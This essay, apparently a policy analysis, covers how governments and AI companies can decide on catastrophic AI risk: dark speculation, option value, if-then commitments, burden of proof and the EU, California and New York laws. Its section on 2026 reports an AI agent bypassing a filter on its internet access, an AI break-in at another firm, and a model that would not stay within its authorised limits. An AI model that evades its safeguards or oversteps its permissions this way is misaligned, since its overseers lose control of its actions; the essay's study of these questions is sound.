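Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, warns that relying on predictions can be dangerous in a fast-changing world. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, hopes that methods like RDM could repair the "fractured conversations" among experts, decision-makers and the public. Repairing these conversations seems more achievable than getting these groups to agree on a probability, because people who disagree about the chance of a failure can still agree about what would cause it.

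### Dark speculation

Using a computer to vary the figures in a scenario won't reveal dangers that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team imagine catastrophes to find such dangers, and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and costly those catastrophes are.

Their model is an exercise the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. Insurers receive a description of an invented attack and estimate what it would cost them. In one scenario, a car bomb with 100 pounds of TNT explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta and scatters radioactive caesium up to ten kilometres downwind. No such attack has happened, but insurers can look up which buildings and workers they cover in the area.

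For AI, an agency would write a similarly detailed story, and the underwriters would estimate the probability of the event over a given period and the losses if it occurred. The agency would combine these figures with estimates for catastrophes that have already happened, publish the updated totals for decision-makers, and repeat the process with a new story. In one of Carpenter and colleagues' examples, a terrorist uses AI to help make a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 subway passengers to it. The story describes the attack step by step, so readers can look for points where someone could have stopped it, for instance by monitoring suspicious requests to the AI.

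Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that have occurred. Each new story moves an event from the first group to the second. People who study only past events ignore the first two groups.

The main formal result is a formula for how much analysts underestimate the danger when they do no organised speculation. Let *λ* be the yearly frequency that the underwriters estimate for an imagined type of catastrophe, and *ξ* the average loss each time it happens. The expected loss is then *λξ* a year. If an analyst still notices a share *π* of this danger without organised speculation, her estimate is too low by (1 − *π*)*λξ*. Her total error is the sum of these amounts over every imagined type of catastrophe.

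For example, suppose the underwriters expect a particular attack once in 200 years and estimate that it would cause a $40 billion loss. The expected loss is then $200 million a year. An analyst who counts only a quarter of the risk would estimate $50 million a year, which is $150 million too low.

However, this calculation measures her error against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true expected loss. If the true figure were $20 million, her $50 million would be much closer than their $200 million. The result therefore shows that ignoring imagined dangers lowers the total. It would show that including them makes the total more accurate only if the underwriters' estimates were reasonably good.

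Carpenter and colleagues also make several simplifying assumptions:

- Catastrophes arrive at random, so one doesn't make another more likely.
- The average loss is finite.
- Nobody forgets an event once somebody has imagined it.
- The underwriters work independently of the people who write the stories.
- The policymaker is neutral towards risk.

They admit that real attacks may come in series after somebody discovers a new weakness, but they think their main conclusion would still hold. The assumption that the average loss is finite matters more for extinction, because Weitzman's theorem concerns cases where the expected loss is infinite.

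Dark speculation begins with scenarios described in words, but underwriters then have to estimate how often each would happen and how large the losses would be. The terrorism exercise mainly asks insurers about losses, so it is a precedent only for the second estimate. Estimating how often an unprecedented AI attack will happen is much harder, and the underwriters would face the same gaps in the evidence that led Narayanan and Kapoor to reject forecasts of extinction.

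Underwriters also have to decide which event to price when they use a detailed story. The chance of this exact bomb exploding at this exact corner is practically zero, so the story has to stand for a wider class of attacks. If one story represents attacks on power grids and another represents attacks by AI agents, someone has to make sure that an AI attack on a power grid isn't counted twice.

### Stories that persuade too easily

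Adding detail to a story can make it more convincing even though it makes the story less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though its scenario was only one way the first could happen and so couldn't be more likely.

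Carpenter and colleagues hope that separating the two jobs will reduce this problem, because underwriters who didn't write a story can treat it sceptically. But Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters had the same problem with stories they hadn't written. It would probably help more to ask one group of underwriters about the full story and another group about its outcome alone. If the first group gives a higher figure, the story's detail has misled some of them.

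The choice of scenarios can also be biased. Carpenter and colleagues expect writers to favour events that resemble past ones, unusually dramatic events, and dangers from their own fields. They recommend varied teams and outside checks, and argue that even biased speculation is better than none if it produces new scenarios. That argument is reasonable if the aim is to list more dangers, but less convincing if a government uses the list to divide its budget, because ten scenarios about rogue AI and none about a gradual loss of human influence could make its priorities worse.

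A government could also overreact to a single story. Carpenter and colleagues warn against answering an imagined end of the world with the strictest possible rules, and say that any worst-case story should include humanity's likely best response. Publishing the stories is also risky because terrorists could learn from them, and a misaligned AI might choose an attack that nobody had prepared for. Keeping some of them secret would reduce these risks but prevent outsiders from checking them.

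### Keeping choices open

Scenarios are more useful if a government can still change its policy after it learns which one it is in. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that the prospect of learning should affect what people do today. Arrow and Fisher considered wild land that a developer could build on now or later. Building destroys the land for good, while waiting keeps both choices open. If people will later know more about what the land is worth, waiting has an extra benefit, called option value, which they overlook if they compare only today's average estimates. Option value exists even for people who don't mind risk.

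The payoff table can show how large the benefit of being able to revise a policy might be. In its first two situations, safeguards cost 10 if they are unnecessary, and they break even if the chance that they are necessary is about 0.92 percent. Now suppose officials may later discover whether the safeguards are necessary. If they aren't, officials can lift them after they have cost only 1. Without safeguards, the catastrophe would come before anyone learned whether they were necessary.

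| Chance that officials learn the answer | Average cost of unnecessary safeguards | Break-even probability |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 10 | 0.92% |
| 50% | 5.5 | 0.51% |
| 100% | 1 | 0.09% |

If officials are sure to learn the answer, the break-even probability is only about a tenth as high. Someone who thinks safeguards are probably unnecessary therefore has a much better reason to accept temporary ones than permanent ones. This supports Dean Ball's case for planning a slowdown now. But the safeguards have to be easy to lift, because the lower break-even probability no longer applies if an agency keeps them after the evidence shows they are useless.

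Arrow and Fisher's argument also assumes that people will learn more while they wait. This is plausible for wild land, because scientists can study it without building on it. But researchers may have to build and test very capable AI to learn how to control it. If so, a halt that stopped this work would keep the choice open but leave people no better prepared to make it. The pauses Bostrom favours avoid this problem because they begin only once such a system exists.

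Delay can have irreversible effects too, since it can lead to deaths that AI might have prevented, let a careless developer take the lead, or create an authority that refuses to dissolve. Climate economists face a similar problem. Charles Kolstad pointed out in 1996 that society can't easily remove greenhouse gases once they are emitted, and that it also can't recover money spent on equipment to reduce them.

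Suppose a one-year pause has drawbacks worth 2 units and lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. In the payoff table, a catastrophe is 1,100 units worse than the full benefits of AI, so the lower risk is worth 11 units and the pause has a net gain of 9. If the pause also has a 1 percent chance of giving an unbeatable lead to a developer whose system then causes a catastrophe, that risk subtracts 11 units, leaving a net loss of 2.

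If only one of two choices is irreversible and useful evidence is on its way, option value favours the other, even without an exact probability. If both could do permanent harm, people have to compare how likely and how serious each harm is. A short pause with a definite end is a better example of keeping choices open than a halt that could last for decades.

### If-then commitments

A government or company can decide in advance which evidence would change its policy. In 2024 Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed "if-then commitments", which tie an action to something an AI system can do. For example, if a model could advise terrorists on biological weapons as well as a human expert could, its developer would have to protect it with strong safeguards or stop offering it.

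People can accept such a commitment without agreeing on when the ability will arrive, or whether it ever will. Someone who thinks it is fifty years away expects almost no burden from the commitment for now, while someone who expects the ability next year also expects the protection to start then. The commitment also suits sceptics who, like many in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, want to see dangerous abilities demonstrated first.

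The leading developers already have policies of this kind. Mengesha describes Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" categories and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company has to apply stronger safeguards. Mengesha mainly objects that each company plans for its own models and treats each kind of danger separately. None of the policies has an explicit plan for a model that copies itself out of the company's control but can't improve itself, or for a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biological laboratories.

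If-then commitments don't require predicting when an ability will appear, but they still require deciding how dangerous it is. A company that had to stop whenever a model could explain basic chemistry would never release anything, while one that stopped only after a model had helped to kill people would act too late. Setting a threshold between these extremes requires judging how much harm each ability is likely to cause.

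Tests also make errors. Suppose a test catches 90 percent of dangerous models but also flags 10 percent of harmless ones. If 50 models in 1,000 are dangerous, the test flags 45 of them, misses 5, and flags 95 harmless ones, so only about a third of its alarms are real. If just 5 models in 1,000 are dangerous, about 4 percent of its alarms are real. Mengesha notes that false alarms damage a trigger's credibility and create pressure to relax it, while missed dangers let harm build up unnoticed. To balance these errors, a company needs some idea of how common dangerous models are.

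A trigger may also come too late. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months, a company tests for it every six months, and safeguards take another three months to build. If the ability passes the trigger just after a test, the safeguards won't be ready for nine months, when the ability will be nearly five times the trigger level. The company therefore has to set the trigger at about a fifth of the level it considers dangerous. If the ability doubled only once a year, the trigger could be set at about 60 percent of that level. Even if a company avoids forecasting when a danger will arrive, it still has to forecast how fast an ability will grow once it appears.

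Secrecy makes this harder for governments. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* warns that if rivals hide their progress, outsiders may see a warning sign only when they already need to act. A government then has to prepare for many dangers, most of which will never occur. Kolt and colleagues similarly want regulators to have the staff and money to act early and to increase their response quickly. Without that capacity, regulators might get a warning in time but be unable to act on it.

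### Did the triggers hold in 2026?

Competition is the most obvious threat to these commitments, because a company that keeps its promise may lose customers to one that made none. Mengesha says the companies' policies contain firm promises to stop or to withhold a model if it lacks the required safeguards. Anthropic weakened its promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

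This exception greatly reduces the value of the promise, because the new policy lets Anthropic continue when competitors are close behind, which is likely to be when the pressure to neglect safety is strongest. Anthropic can reasonably reply that if it stopped alone, less careful companies might build the same systems anyway. That possibility is a reason to seek agreements that bind several companies, but it also means that a single company's promise is weak protection.

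Later in 2026, companies did pause some of their work. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, despite its revised policy, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, an OpenAI agent got around a filter meant to block its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI stopped the training run and announced a wider pause for its most capable models.

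These cases show that companies sometimes stop even while competing. But they mostly stopped after something had gone wrong, not because a test had warned them. Some of the pauses lasted only weeks, and a company whose AI has just broken into another firm's systems also has legal and commercial reasons to stop. These cases are therefore poor evidence that a company would keep a promise to pause for a year when no incident had embarrassed it.

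One decision by OpenAI came closer to what supporters of if-then commitments want, because a test led the company to withhold a model before customers could use it. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits.

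OpenAI's highest formal trigger had a milder effect. On 1 September the company placed an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in its "Critical" category for cyberattacks, and two days later it began a limited release with restrictions on what the model would do. This may be how such a trigger should work, since it is meant to require better safeguards, not necessarily to stop a release. Whether it worked depends on how good the safeguards were, and a company that wants to sell the model has an incentive to judge them generously.

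Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their if-then plans for a common set of scenarios. Each could then see the others' plans, which might make cooperation easier, because experiments on climate policy have found that people contribute much less to preventing a disaster when they don't know where the threshold is. Companies could also deposit a bond that they would lose if they didn't act when their own triggers were met. The bond would have to be large, since $100 million would do little to deter a company that expected a three-month delay to cost it $3 billion.

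## Who should decide, and on what justification?

A company that sets its own trigger for pausing also decides how much danger everybody else must accept. Calculation alone can't settle that choice, because it also depends on how much evidence is enough, whether restricting safe AI is a worse mistake than permitting dangerous AI, who should bear the losses, and who has to prove their case when the evidence is inconclusive. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree on these questions.

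### How the cost of error changes the evidence needed

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that even accepting a scientific claim involves an ethical judgment. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the possibility of such mistakes "inductive risk".

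The payoff table shows how much difference this can make. Its break-even probability was about 0.9 percent for safeguards but 6.4 percent for a halt, mainly because an unnecessary halt is a much worse mistake than unnecessary safeguards. Suppose a sceptic starts by giving each danger a 0.1 percent chance. To adopt safeguards, she needs evidence that is about 9 times as likely to appear if they are necessary as if they aren't. To accept a halt, she needs evidence that is about 69 times as likely to appear if nothing less than a halt would be enough as it is otherwise.

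The severity of a mistake is a reason to act on weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the danger more likely. A decision-maker could therefore support safeguards while still thinking nobody will ever need them.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner had expected this reply, and argued that settling on a probability also means accepting a claim on incomplete evidence. Jeffrey's division of labour is attractive when experts roughly agree, but it is less helpful for AI, because a politician who asks for the probability of catastrophe may hear anything from nearly zero to more than 90 percent.

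Value judgments can also affect the evidence before anyone estimates a probability. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas described a study of the chemical dioxin in which groups of pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of rat livers. Counting every doubtful case as a tumour raises the chance of restricting a harmless dose, while counting only clear cases raises the chance of permitting a harmful one.

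Researchers who grade the evidence on AI face a similar choice. Uuk and colleagues, who rated most of the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible", suggest that more generous grading may be prudent because the consequences would be so serious. But if officials who read those generous grades also demand less evidence because the consequences would be serious, the severity of the harm counts twice. It is safer to publish the grades under both strict and generous standards, as Uuk and colleagues also do, and let officials decide how cautious to be.

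They also advise regulators against demanding the same standard of evidence for every kind of risk. Researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous abilities realistically and responsibly. For example, nobody should release a system onto the internet to find out whether it can survive there. The difficulty of testing is a good reason not to treat missing evidence as a sign of safety. But the permanence of the harm is a better reason to lower the standard for action, because lowering it wherever testing is difficult would give priority to whichever dangers are hardest to test.

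### Beliefs that reasonable people can reject

A policy can be expected to do more good than harm and still lack a justification that the people it restricts should accept. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it a core principle of liberal democracy that the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think this matters most when a policy imposes heavy and uneven burdens. For example, a ban on open release would require sacrifices from some companies and users because of a danger they may not believe in. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is less important for forecasts to satisfy every reasonable person when the stakes of a policy are lower, as with preparing for economic disruption.

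Tokson replies that this principle, taken seriously, would invalidate a large share of existing laws and prevent most new ones. Reasonable people disagree about how harmful many chemicals are at low doses and how many accidents a speed limit prevents, yet governments regulate chemicals and set speed limits. This objection is strong if the principle covers every disputed fact behind a law.

A narrower principle is easier to defend. Rawls, the best-known source of this way of thinking, wanted citizens to settle constitutional matters and questions of basic justice using reasons that others could accept, and to rely on scientific conclusions only where these aren't controversial. He didn't have in mind ordinary regulation, which would include a duty to report AI accidents. A decades-long halt enforced by an international authority comes much closer to a constitutional question, so Rawls's version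 would count more heavily against such a halt than against safeguards.

People can also reject the belief behind a law and still accept that an elected legislature had the right to pass it. They have more reason to accept this if they had a fair chance to argue against the law and can campaign to repeal it. An authority that nobody could later remove would lack that justification, even if it relied on excellent probability estimates.

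### Risks that nobody agreed to

Narayanan and Kapoor apply their principle to governments, but AI developers also impose risks on other people. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees takes a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth. The expected loss is 80,000 lives, of which only about 0.05 are the company's own employees. If reasonable people can reject the belief that the system is dangerous, they can also reject the company's belief that it is safe.

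Liberal states have long used force to stop people from endangering others. The disagreement is about how much evidence of danger they need first. A state may need a special justification because, unlike a company, it can use force, but the principle that the state should respect freedom doesn't determine how much evidence is enough.

Consent can't be a condition for every risk, because a single objector could then stop everyone else from driving. Hansson proposed a weaker condition in 2003, under which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but most people also benefit from roads. By this standard, people who would get few of AI's benefits have a stronger complaint about its risks than people who can expect new medicines from it.

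The same standard applies to restrictions. Patients who would die during a long halt haven't agreed to it, and some would gain nothing from the extra safety. Future people can't agree to either policy. Circular A-4, in a passage that Farber quotes, calls for "some consideration of their interest", but officials still have to decide how much.

### Who has to prove their case?

The burden of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The Wingspread version of the precautionary principle puts it on whoever proposes a dangerous activity. Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict AI, though they say that anyone who used a low risk estimate to justify restrictive policies should face the same scrutiny.

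A burden of proof that nobody can meet can decide the dispute in advance, whichever side bears it. Requiring companies to prove that a model will never escape control amounts to a ban, because no company can prove that. If governments must first prove that an unprecedented catastrophe is coming, which is also impossible, there will be no rules until it is too late. A fair burden therefore has to be one that somebody could meet, and the evidence required should depend on the measure. A government should need little evidence to require accident reports, but a great deal to stop all research.

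It also makes sense to ask for evidence from whoever can produce it most easily. Drug companies have to test a new medicine before they sell it, partly because they have the medicine and the data. AI companies likewise have the models and the records of how the models behave. If regulators had to prove danger while companies had no duty to test or disclose anything, a company could protect itself by not looking for problems.

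### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Bengio chaired, called the problem of timing the "evidence dilemma", and the 2026 edition returned to it. Governments that act early on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove unnecessary or ineffective, but if they wait for strong evidence, AI may advance too quickly for them to prepare.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. He agreed that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill wasn't based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their abilities were heading.

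*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that a very high standard of evidence can lead governments to neglect some dangers systematically, because easily measured harms get more attention and the industry produces much of the research about itself. It points out that tobacco companies delayed regulation for years by asking for more evidence. That example shows that people can abuse such requests, but it doesn't show that alarm about AI is justified, because the evidence that tobacco was harmful was already strong.

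Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2025) defend evidence-based policy in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*. They want governments to help create the evidence rather than simply wait for it, through testing before release, monitoring afterwards, more disclosure, and legal protection for outside researchers. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell also want "evidence-seeking" rules first, and list 15 goals for them. The two groups therefore agree much more on what to do next than the dispute over the phrase "evidence-based" suggests.

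Evidence-seeking rules impose a relatively small burden and are useful whether AI turns out to be safe or dangerous. But they only postpone the dilemma, because officials will still have to decide which findings justify a restriction. They also work only if the findings arrive in time. Someone who expects a sudden and irreversible loss of control, as MIRI does, will think that disclosure rules alone might help officials see a disaster coming but wouldn't prevent it.

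### What the laws require

Legislators in Europe and the United States have passed laws on catastrophic dangers from AI, none of which sets a numerical limit on the probability of catastrophe.

The EU's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from the most capable general-purpose models and significantly affects the European market because of their reach or "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole. The full definition, quoted by the medical device consultancy Emergo by UL, also requires that the effects can spread at scale, but it sets no minimum number of deaths.

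Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts drafted. The code requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, either in numbers or in words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for severity. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, explains that companies should base these estimates on model evaluations, risk modelling and monitoring after release.

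Samwald and colleagues also mention the precautionary principle, but give it a modest role. Where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment, companies should extrapolate from current trends when identifying possible risks. Companies thus use the principle to decide which dangers they must examine. Whether a company must withhold a model depends on criteria it writes itself. It has to define measurable levels of risk based on what the model can do, add a safety margin for errors in its tests and safeguards, and proceed only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

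California relies mainly on disclosure. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, report critical safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers.

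New York's legislature originally went further. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or causing at least $1 billion in damage. After negotiations with the governor, the final law, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach much more closely.

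| Law | Harm it covers | Probability it asks for | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act with its code | Serious, foreseeable effects at scale | An estimate, in numbers or words | The company must not proceed if it judges the risk unacceptable |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | None, but the risk must be "foreseeable and material" | No ban |
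| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | None, but the risk must be "unreasonable" | Ban if the risk is unreasonable |

By using words such as "material" and "unreasonable", these laws still leave a court, an agency or the company to judge what probability of harm is too high. The law has long worked this way, and judges rarely need a number to decide whether a driver was careless. But they can compare that driver with many others, while anyone judging whether a model might evade control has no similar cases to draw on.

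The California definition avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't require anyone to believe in extinction. Even the superforecasters thought an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or enormous damage was more likely than not by 2050. Their question covered more kinds of event than the law does, but their answer suggests that a sceptic about extinction could still accept the law's premise. A law justified this way satisfies Narayanan and Kapoor's principle much better than one that depends on a forecast of human extinction. It is less useful against a gradual loss of human influence, which might never produce a single incident with 50 victims.

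The laws also differ in how much they require. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 calls the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. SB 53's strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. For a company at that threshold, the bill's largest fine, $1 million per violation, is 0.2 percent of revenue, while the AI Act's largest fine under its rules for general-purpose models, €15 million, is about 3 percent. The European code also requires much more work, including advanced testing, access for outside evaluators and protection against theft of the model.

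Companies can choose whether to follow the code, but they must still meet their duties under the Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

California's law can also give a company's promises more force, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework may have to pay a fine. The company can still weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

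### Who judges what is acceptable?

Fry (2025) objects in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that calling a possible harm a "risk" implies that somebody has worked out how likely it is. The AI Act sorts many uses of AI into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk, largely by what a system does, such as screening job applicants, rather than by measured probabilities. Fry argues that the labels make political choices about whose interests matter look like objective calculations.

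Fry's example from food safety shows how much such calculations can differ. Inspectors in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom worked under the same European rules, but their countries scored risks by different methods and reached different results. AI companies that rate their own models could differ at least as much, and each has a commercial reason to prefer "moderate" to "critical". Her criticism is a good reason to compare and check the ratings. Dropping the word "risk" wouldn't help much, because officials would still have to decide which harms deserve attention.

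Under the European code, the company decides both how large the risk is and how much risk is acceptable. It has the most information about the size of the risk, but it has no special authority to decide how much is acceptable, since almost everyone who would bear the risk is outside the company.

Samwald and colleagues partly make up for this by requiring written reasons. Before releasing a model, a company must tell the EU's AI Office why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it used, and what conditions would invalidate its justification. It must also describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. These requirements put part of the burden of proof on the developer without demanding proof of complete safety. The reasons are most useful if independent experts can examine them, but confidentiality may prevent that.

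If elected or appointed officials chose the weight on the worst case (α), as Farber proposes, voters could challenge it more easily than an assumption inside a computer model. But the result also depends on the range of probabilities, so an official who wanted safeguards could get them by raising either α or the top of the range. Officials should therefore publish both α and the range, and explain any change to either. They should also use the same α for the danger of a halt as for the danger of AI, or explain why they don't.

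For the written explanation, Farber suggests borrowing from the rules for environmental impact statements. Under regulations from 1986, American agencies that lacked important information had to say so, explain why it mattered, and summarise the credible evidence. They had to consider catastrophic effects even if the probability was low, as long as the analysis had credible scientific support and wasn't pure conjecture. The White House council responsible for these regulations withdrew them in 2025, but they show that a government can require officials to consider unlikely catastrophes without requiring a probability estimate or accepting unsupported claims.

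Some regulators have gone further and set a numerical limit. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to its neighbours' existing risk of dying in an accident. A legislature could write a similar limit for AI, but nobody today could check whether a model met it. The legislature could instead decide which abilities require which protections, as companies currently do for themselves, and let independent experts test whether a model has those abilities. An agency could update the list as AI changed, as long as it published its reasons and the legislature could overrule it.
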